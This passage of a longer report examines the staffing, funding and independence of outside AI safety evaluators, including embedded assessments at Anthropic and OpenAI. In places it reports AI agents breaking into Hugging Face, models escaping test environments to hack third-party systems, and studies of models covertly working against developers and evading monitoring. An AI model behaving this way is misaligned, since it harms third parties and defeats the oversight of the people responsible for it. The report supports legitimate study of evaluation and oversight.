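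That share is uncertain and could easily be higher than the 15% in the table, which is the proportion of MATS alumni in Clay's data who had done an earlier fellowship. An earlier fellowship is only a rough proxy for having worked in the field. The *Roadmap* says, based on anecdotes, that the typical person who gets into a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or something equivalent.

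A smaller error in the opposite direction comes from counting some departures twice. MATS measures the share of graduates still in the field some time after they finish, so the 20% who are not include people who took a job in the field and later left. If the model is run for several years, the exit rate subtracts some of them again.

To match McAleese's growth estimates of 21% to 26% a year, the field would need only 174 to 204 new people after replacing those who leave, or about half of MATS's 360 graduates. MATS is far from the only source of recruits, so a large majority of all fellows either were already in the field, left it or work somewhere McAleese did not count. The table's last row is implausible for the same reason. Employers with too few supervisors could not absorb 1,600 newcomers in a year, and training more juniors would not help them much.

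MATS has started a residency for researchers who are further along in their careers, with up to 30 places a year. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to Larkin, and the top of that range is more than the AI Security Institute offered its director. If some residents become supervisors, the residency could help the field more than another cohort of beginners would.

### Visas, money and the pull of two cities

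Anyone who wants to follow this route from outside Britain or the United States will probably have to travel. The full-time technical fellowships on Larkin's map include MATS in Berkeley and London, LASR Labs in London, ERA in Cambridge and Astra in Berkeley. The mentors are in much the same places. MATS's *Stream overview* lists research groups in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington. MATS accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases.

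MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international. It supports applications for the J-1, a temporary American visa for exchange visitors. This covers the 12-week programme, but a fellow who then gets a job in California needs another way to stay. The extension is in London, so some fellows must also deal with the British immigration system. Nationality rules or security clearance requirements may also bar international fellows from government posts.

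Stipends have made the full-time programmes more accessible. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, and ARENA covers travel, visa costs and accommodation. Money is more of a problem earlier, when trainees need a publication to be competitive and the part-time programmes that help them get one are unpaid. Someone with a well-paid software job can afford to work unpaid more easily than a recent graduate in Lagos or Manila.

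Applicants also need to write well in English. The general application for MATS asks for two answers of about 200 to 600 words each. MATS's selection analysis found that applicants whose text looked AI-generated were implicitly penalised. This may be a sensible way to find people who think for themselves, but it could also count against a good researcher who used a language model to correct their English.

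Local courses can let people train without giving up a job or applying for a visa. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes one in Australia with 14 in-person sessions, whose participants included full-time software engineers. Each participant paid a bond of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and finished a project. Only nineteen people completed the course.

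Much less is known about Africa, India, Latin America, South-East Asia and China. None of the nine fellowships in Clay's data or the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit is based in these regions, so neither source gives intake or placement numbers for them. In China and India, university research groups are probably the main training route, given how many papers they publish on AI safety and on attacking models. Fellowship statistics may therefore miss capable red-teamers, such as a student who learns to break image classifiers at Tsinghua.

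Neither MATS nor Clay has published graduates' locations, so it is also unclear whether international fellows go home afterwards. If half of MATS's 360 graduates a year are international and 80% stay in the field, 144 people a year could strengthen expertise either in their own countries or in Britain and the United States. One reason to expect the latter is that around 60% of the technical staff in McAleese's count work for organisations with head offices in the Bay Area or London.

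Two alumni featured on MATS's home page went from Australia to Britain's AI Security Institute. Joseph Bloom, who studied at the University of Melbourne, now leads its model transparency team. Jay Bailey returned to Australia after the fellowship but later worked for the institute. MATS chose both for its publicity, so they are not a representative sample. Still, the British government gained two people who know how to study frontier models, and a future Australian testing team would have to compete with London to hire them.

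## What an outside evaluation involves and how many people it takes

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Because METR published an account of its process as well as its conclusions, this study is a good example of an outside evaluation from start to finish.

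### From the first agreement to the published report

An evaluation starts with an agreement on what the evaluators will check and what they may see. "Is this company's AI safe?" is too vague to test, so evaluators break it into claims that evidence could disprove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four, all about whether a model covertly works against its developers:

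- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Evaluators need different access to check each claim. The first requires training records, and the third requires logs of what the model did inside the company. An evaluator who doesn't know how a developer trains its models may not think to ask for the right records, so this step takes inside knowledge of the industry. It also takes someone who can negotiate a contract.

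It also matters when outside testers get access. They used to get the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. METR has also tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission.

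Developers also set conditions for outside assessors. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for them, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Evaluators also have to show they can keep secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it has spent more on security since. Even an organisation of 35 people needs someone who can defend it against hackers.

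Building the tests takes research design, machine learning engineering and knowledge of the field behind the danger being tested for, such as virology or software exploits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers. They also want auditors to confirm that each test measures what it is meant to and resembles real use.

METR's study of Anthropic relied largely on existing data, including benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Designing the study meant deciding which models and periods to compare.

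Running the tests is mostly engineering. Evaluators have to keep AI agents working for hours, often on the developer's computers and within its usage limits. They may also have to interview people, a skill few machine learning engineers have practised. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots."

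The results then need interpreting, which takes statistics and years of seeing how benchmarks can be misleading. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. It settled on "around twice" and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

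Two competent readers can disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The evaluator and the company then negotiate what the public may read. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.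 It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered, so an evaluator needs a writer who can judge what a competitor could infer from a sentence.

The evaluators should then state in the published report how far readers can trust it and for how long. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. They want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. They also suggest that company boards, and in some cases regulators, get the full report while the public gets a redacted one.

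### Levels of assurance

Two evaluators can both report that they found no serious problem, yet deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference, which grade the audit rather than the company's safety.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.

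At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors assume even less and examine the full range of a company's systems and processes. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, such as by hiding a second, more dangerous model on an undisclosed cluster. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots to make them feasible.

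METR's study of Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, because METR interviewed staff and used internal data on the company as a whole. But the study covered only one risk, and Brundage and colleagues say an audit should cover four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

### The embedded assessments of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

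The METR team has six people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require redactions of some sensitive findings. But 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, and that the team's access was close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

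OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo set out its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects further terms from the companies' statements.

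| Assessor | Team and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people, from October | internal tools and systems, close to an employee's | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people, four months | selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records; approved staff | two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
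| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks from early December | a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected internal tests | one report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | two assessments planned, one agreed only in outline | checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | a team of interpretability researchers | model internals | mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

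A dash means the terms are missing, not that METR cannot publish.

Transluce's announcement says that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives cannot settle. The public version will leave out everything Transluce learns about unreleased models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will miss an important part of the findings.

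If an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx complained that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

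By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to tell whether models might act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Nightingale researchers who also worried that Apollo might reach no definitive finding. Six skilled people could therefore work for four months without getting an answer.

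Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to outside checking. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He still welcomes the four agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. METR's agreement seems the strongest in one respect, because METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within the agreed training run.

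### Whether companies act on the findings

Developers seldom show publicly that an outside evaluation has changed anything. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by four researchers at the Belfer Center, a Harvard policy institute, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations produced from March 2023 to August 2026.

The researchers extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and credited the evaluation.

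The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding, because a developer counts as not having responded if it fixes a weakness quietly or announces a fix without saying who found the problem. Companies have good reason to keep some fixes quiet, since describing a repaired jailbreak could help people find the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic may have quietly fixed many of the weaknesses that the UK's AI Security Institute helped them find. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company fixed a weakness quietly or ignored it, and that is a large part of the problem outside evaluation is supposed to solve.

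Evaluators in the study published more than ten reports a month on average, which suggests that many people worldwide can test a model in some way. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments use public products and information. Far fewer people have done the kind of work that METR did at Anthropic.

The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

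### What the law requires

American lawmakers have started to write such rules, mostly around independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would audit AI developers. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes where the main proposals stood in mid-November.

Illinois passed the first of these laws in July 2026. It requires outside auditors to measure companies against their own promises, so a company with vague promises could presumably pass more easily than one with demanding promises. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objected that the state had ordered an audit by a profession that does not exist.

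Massachusetts may go further with its Mass Wins Act, part of which would require an annual audit of whether companies follow their safety practices and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would see models in advance and could question companies. In mid-November the bill was in conference, where legislators reconcile different versions, so its terms could still change.

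The federal FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits of how the largest developers monitor and reduce risks. Auditors would judge whether those practices are good enough and whether the company follows them. Safety advocates and AI companies have both praised this part of the bill, but Irwin thought the bill unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill, under which the government would do some of the work until there are enough IVOs.

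In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. A shortage of qualified evaluators can therefore excuse a company from outside testing.

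New York's RAISE Act originally required companies to hire an outside auditor, but legislators dropped the requirement before the governor signed the bill.

### A staffing estimate

Irwin's sources doubt there are enough people to carry out a law like the one proposed in Massachusetts. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask".

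Apollo's pilot uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. Evaluations every four months, as in the Massachusetts bill, would mean three a year, or 72 person-months. That is the full-time work of six people. If ten developers each had two evaluators, the total would be:

10 developers × 2 evaluators × 3 evaluations × 24 person-months ÷ 12 = 120 people

The calculation assumes that all six people work full-time, that the teams move from one evaluation to the next without a break, and that Apollo's pilot is a typical size. None of this is certain. One check on the size is METR's work at Anthropic, which took two and a half people eleven weeks, or only about 6.3 person-months.

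| Change to the assumptions | People needed |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| One evaluator per developer | 60 |
| Five developers instead of ten | 60 |
| Apollo's six people each work half-time | 60 |
| One evaluation a year | 40 |
| Evaluations the size of METR's at Anthropic | 32 |
| A quarter of working time goes on leave, training and gaps between jobs | 160 |
| A separate evaluation of Apollo's size for each of the four kinds of risk | 480 |

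The last row matters most for a law intended to cover catastrophic risk in general. Apollo's six people are studying whether models subvert their developers, not whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or whether a spy could steal its weights. Few teams could cover all three risks, so each developer would need several teams.

Even the central estimate of 120 testers is nearly five times the 25 technical staff METR lists. METR also has about ten people in other roles, and at that ratio an organization with 120 testers would have around 170 people in total. METR, Apollo and Transluce together had about 65 full-time equivalents in McAleese's 2025 count. If all of them, including non-technical staff, had worked only on testing, they would have covered a little over half of the 120.

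The embedded assessments already take up much of these organisations' capacity. If the six people METR has at Anthropic are all technical, they make up almost a quarter of METR's technical staff, before it sends anyone to OpenAI. Apollo's six would have been about a third of its estimated staff in 2025.

In principle, 120 people is not many. It is about one MATS cohort, and the AI Security Institute alone has over 100 technical staff. But a team also needs somebody who can negotiate access, notice what is missing and defend a conclusion against the company's experts, and METR has had trouble hiring such people. If each team of six had two of them, the central estimate of 120 would include 40.

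The second evaluator for each developer is the easiest part of the estimate to cut. It requires another 60 people and would often repeat the first evaluator's work. Having it check a different risk would be more useful, although a single evaluator's mistakes would then be harder to detect.

### How much of the work AI can do

METR could hardly have investigated the Hugging Face break-in without AI. The agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR had AI models read this material. METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million.

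If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, they came to roughly a billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 36 years of full-time work to read them. AI already does more of this kind of reading than any evaluator could hire people to do. METR spent roughly $400,000 on its AI analyses, less than its top advertised salary for one year.

AI agents can also do a growing share of ordinary research tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that, of the tasks its agents received in October that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Evaluators spend much of their week on jobs of this length, such as repairing a test environment or plotting results.

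If running tests and reviewing the output takes 60% of an evaluation, and AI halves that time, the central estimate would fall by 30%, from 120 people to 84. The 60% and the halving are both guesses, and the saving could soon be larger if the tools keep improving at this rate. But the amount of work may also grow. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and more capable agents leave longer records to check.

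The savings also depend on whether evaluators can trust the tools. METR had doubts about its AI readers' findings, and people can check only a small part of the AI readers' work. If the AI readers overlooked something serious in 13 of the 1,300 transcripts, for example, METR staff who reread 100 at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all 13. Rereading 300 would cut this to roughly 3%, but at a million tokens per transcript, it would take one person more than eight years.

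Evaluators may also be unable to choose their tools freely. At Anthropic, METR analysed data with tokens from the company it was assessing. At OpenAI, Transluce can use only some of its own tools. A closely related model is a poor choice for analysing the data when evaluators are checking whether a developer's models work against human oversight. A competitor's model would be better, but few developers would want their training records to pass through it. An open-weight model on a secure computer avoids both problems but is somewhat less capable.

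Other parts of the work will need a person for some time, even as tools improve. Someone has to decide which of a company's claims are worth testing, and whether an employee in an interview is being careful or evasive. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it. Someone also has to decide whether a redaction leaves the public with a false impression, and refuse to sign the report if it does. AI could draft the arguments for each of these decisions, but a regulator or a court will want a named person to be accountable for them.

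Senior staff make most of these decisions, so AI tools are likely to reduce the number of people an evaluation needs but do little to ease the shortage of people who can lead one.

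## How a small pool of evaluators affects independence

The few people who can lead an evaluation of a frontier model tend to know each other, and many have had the same employers, funders and mentors. An evaluator is independent if it can publish an unwelcome finding without risking its income, its staff's careers or its future access to models. In a field this small, all three may depend on a handful of companies and foundations.

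The most detailed criticism of evaluators' independence concerns the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the members' ties to AI companies and to charities linked with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

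Bak-Coleman cites a paper from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) for the claim that many of these groups grew on effective altruism money. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at the centre have also studied the AI safety community. According to CITP's summary of their work, the community's members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures that they keep a say in debates about AI.

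Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding. He argues that the public would not trust evaluators of BP and Shell who had similar ties to the oil industry, whatever their intentions. He used AI extensively to draw his map and asked readers to report mistakes, so individual links are worth checking against the sources he cites.

### Shared funders

A donor can influence an evaluator without asking for a favourable report. If most of the money comes from one donor, managers will hesitate to start work that the donor might dislike, and people whose ideas are very different from the donor's may never get a grant.

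The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists about $550 million of giving to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million, or nearly three-quarters of the total. The concentration index is about 0.55 across the listed funders, compared with 0.03 across the employers in McAleese's count. The funding figures are best guesses that leave out governments and count some money twice. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower, at $351 million. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

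Coefficient also supports several parts of the evaluation process. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in with METR, and METR used a modified version of Epoch's capabilities index to study Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also lists its support for the MATS fellowship and for two tests that evaluators use before models are released, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology.

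Some donors have also invested in the developers. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Such connections predate Anthropic. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an early AI safety institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

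These ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. A donor with shares in a developer gains from a mild report, while a donor who believes AI could kill everyone may be more impressed by an alarming one. Some critics object to the evaluators' links with the companies, and others to their links with effective altruism.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money on the recommendation of Tallinn's fund, so a donor can still have a stake in a company METR assesses.

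Other evaluators have different rules:

| Evaluator | Payment from developers | Donations from developers' staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | none, apart from free tokens | refuses them from frontier companies |
| Transluce | allowed if disclosed; no paid evaluations so far | 38% of revenue in 2025 |
| Apollo Research | generally asks for a fair market rate | — |

A dash means that the published norms don't cover the point.

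Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so employees of a competitor provided almost a third of its recent income. Transluce bars funders from editorial control and publishes the percentages, which lets readers take the conflict of interest into account but doesn't remove it.

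Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations, a practice also found in established industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. These rules make its income easy to explain, but a developer that dislikes a report could still stop hiring it.

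Some evidence suggests that donors have less control than their share of the money implies. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data set of 323 events since 2005, shows that money and research attention rarely align, and that one often follows the other by years. Coefficient says that it was slow to expand its technical safety funding, and that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income from a single source. But the newer money is not always more independent. In the bulletin's forecast, Coefficient's share falls to about 56% in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to start giving around $250 million a year.

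### Staff with ties to developers

Evaluators may go easy on a company because they have friends there, still own its shares or would like to work there. None of this requires dishonesty. An evaluator who trusts a former colleague might accept an explanation that a stranger would check.

One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi reported this in September 2026, along with Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable answer about the investigation, but it doesn't cover METR's later agreement to assess OpenAI from the inside. The investigator would have a much clearer conflict if they took part in that assessment.

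METR acknowledges that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works at Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts staff from those companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) compares these connections with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under that standard.

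The Forum's standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, also has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it is lenient about family and friends. In his hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator four times his salary halfway through the evaluation. METR's own policy is broader and requires a written account of staff conflicts. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who read that account would trust the assessment materially less. A spouse or a job offer would surely count, but METR applies the test itself.

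AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to judge what models can do. Published results give this reply some support. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, which left most of his main questions unanswered, and found METR's report far more revealing. METR has also said publicly that Anthropic's models might have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds when Anthropic thought they had not.

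Evaluators who were completely captive would not publish such things. A milder bias is harder to rule out, because outsiders never see the original wording of sentences that an author softened.

Barring people from assessing a recent employer would barely shrink the pool of evaluators. METR could keep Joe Benton off work on Anthropic and Josh Engels off work on Google for a year, and each could still assess every other developer. But barring anyone with a close friend at a developer might leave almost nobody in Berkeley to do the work.

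### Access that developers can withdraw

No US law yet requires developers to show unreleased models to outside evaluators, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR's own account is the best evidence of how the small pool of evaluators affects its work. For METR's early 2026 risk report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. It later wrote that the need for good working relationships had influenced both this choice and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

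These choices could matter a lot to someone deciding which company to worry about. A silent exit also hides the most suspicious case, because a company that expected bad results could leave without the public ever knowing it had taken part. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But an evaluator that could demand access would have had no reason to offer a silent exit.

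Confidentiality adds to the problem. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to comment on developers only from public information and to avoid blanket statements, such as saying that no lab is close to being able to do a particular task. The rule is sensible because a denial from someone with inside knowledge can reveal a secret. But it also limits what some of the people who know most about the companies can say about them in public.

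Scarcity could help evaluators. If only three organisations have the skill and reputation to make a safety claim believable, a developer that falls out with one cannot easily replace it. Apollo felt able to complain about OpenAI's limits while its assessment there was still under way. But scarcity helps only if the developer needs an evaluation, and at present it can decline one or choose a less demanding evaluator.

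### Shared methods that miss the same flaws

Several evaluators can check each other's work, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three evaluators each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw of that kind is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that in some cases they err together, perhaps because they all run the same test. In those cases either all of them find the flaw or none does. The formula is:

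Chance that all miss = c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Here p is each evaluator's chance of missing the flaw, n is the number of evaluators, and c is the sharing rate, the fraction of cases in which they err together. With a sharing rate of one half:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635

All three now miss the flaw about 16% of the time, six times as often as before. The sharing rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for AI evaluators. The table shows how much this result depends on that rate.

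| Evaluators | No shared errors | Sharing rate 10% | Sharing rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 15.1% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 3.0% | 15.0% |

When evaluators share half their errors, hiring more of them soon helps little. If each has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that they all miss it can't fall below 15%, however many are hired.

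A less skilled evaluator with different methods can be more useful than another skilled one with the same methods. Two evaluators with a sharing rate of one half both miss the flaw 19.5% of the time, and adding a third of the same kind reduces this to 16.4%. Adding an outsider who misses 80% of such flaws, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, reduces it to 15.6%. This is a reason to include people whom the leading evaluators would reject as too weak, provided they work differently.

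Testing contractors have been a common point of failure for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from, or while using, a third party's test environment and broke into the systems of three organisations. Google's Gemini also broke into three companies during a test that the contractor Irregular ran. Willison (2026) relays that Irregular was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All four developers relied on the same contractor and had incidents, though the same technical flaw need not have caused them all. METR, in an initial scan of its own evaluations, found no sign of agents hacking third parties.

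Evaluators may also agree too readily on which risks to look for. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of AI safety's technical agenda to a single paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the field's wider direction to effective altruism. Campos and Schiff repeat other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". For a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk coming to think alike.

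Cost has the same effect. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It also finds that AI safety fellowships reflect the field's "methodological insularity". An evaluator trained that way might be excellent at getting a model to write an exploit but not know how to test whether the model makes lonely users more dependent on it.

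The evaluators differ somewhat, which is a reason to think the sharing rate is below one half. Apollo looks for models that scheme against their developers, Goodfire examines models' internals, and SecureBio studies biological risk. But evaluators who cover different risks are not checking each other's work, and the table applies only to those who look for the same flaw.

A developer could measure the sharing rate by planting known flaws in a test model and recording which evaluators miss which. If J is the share of flaws that all three miss, then:

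c = (J − p³) ÷ (p − p³)

If three evaluators each missed 30% of the planted flaws, and 10% of the flaws were missed by all three, the sharing rate would be about 27%. Measuring this rate would take a few dozen planted flaws and some evaluators willing to have their failures counted.

### How well the proposed safeguards work

In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to accept five conditions:

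- Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
- Each developer uses several evaluators with different viewpoints and expertise, and lets them report disagreements.
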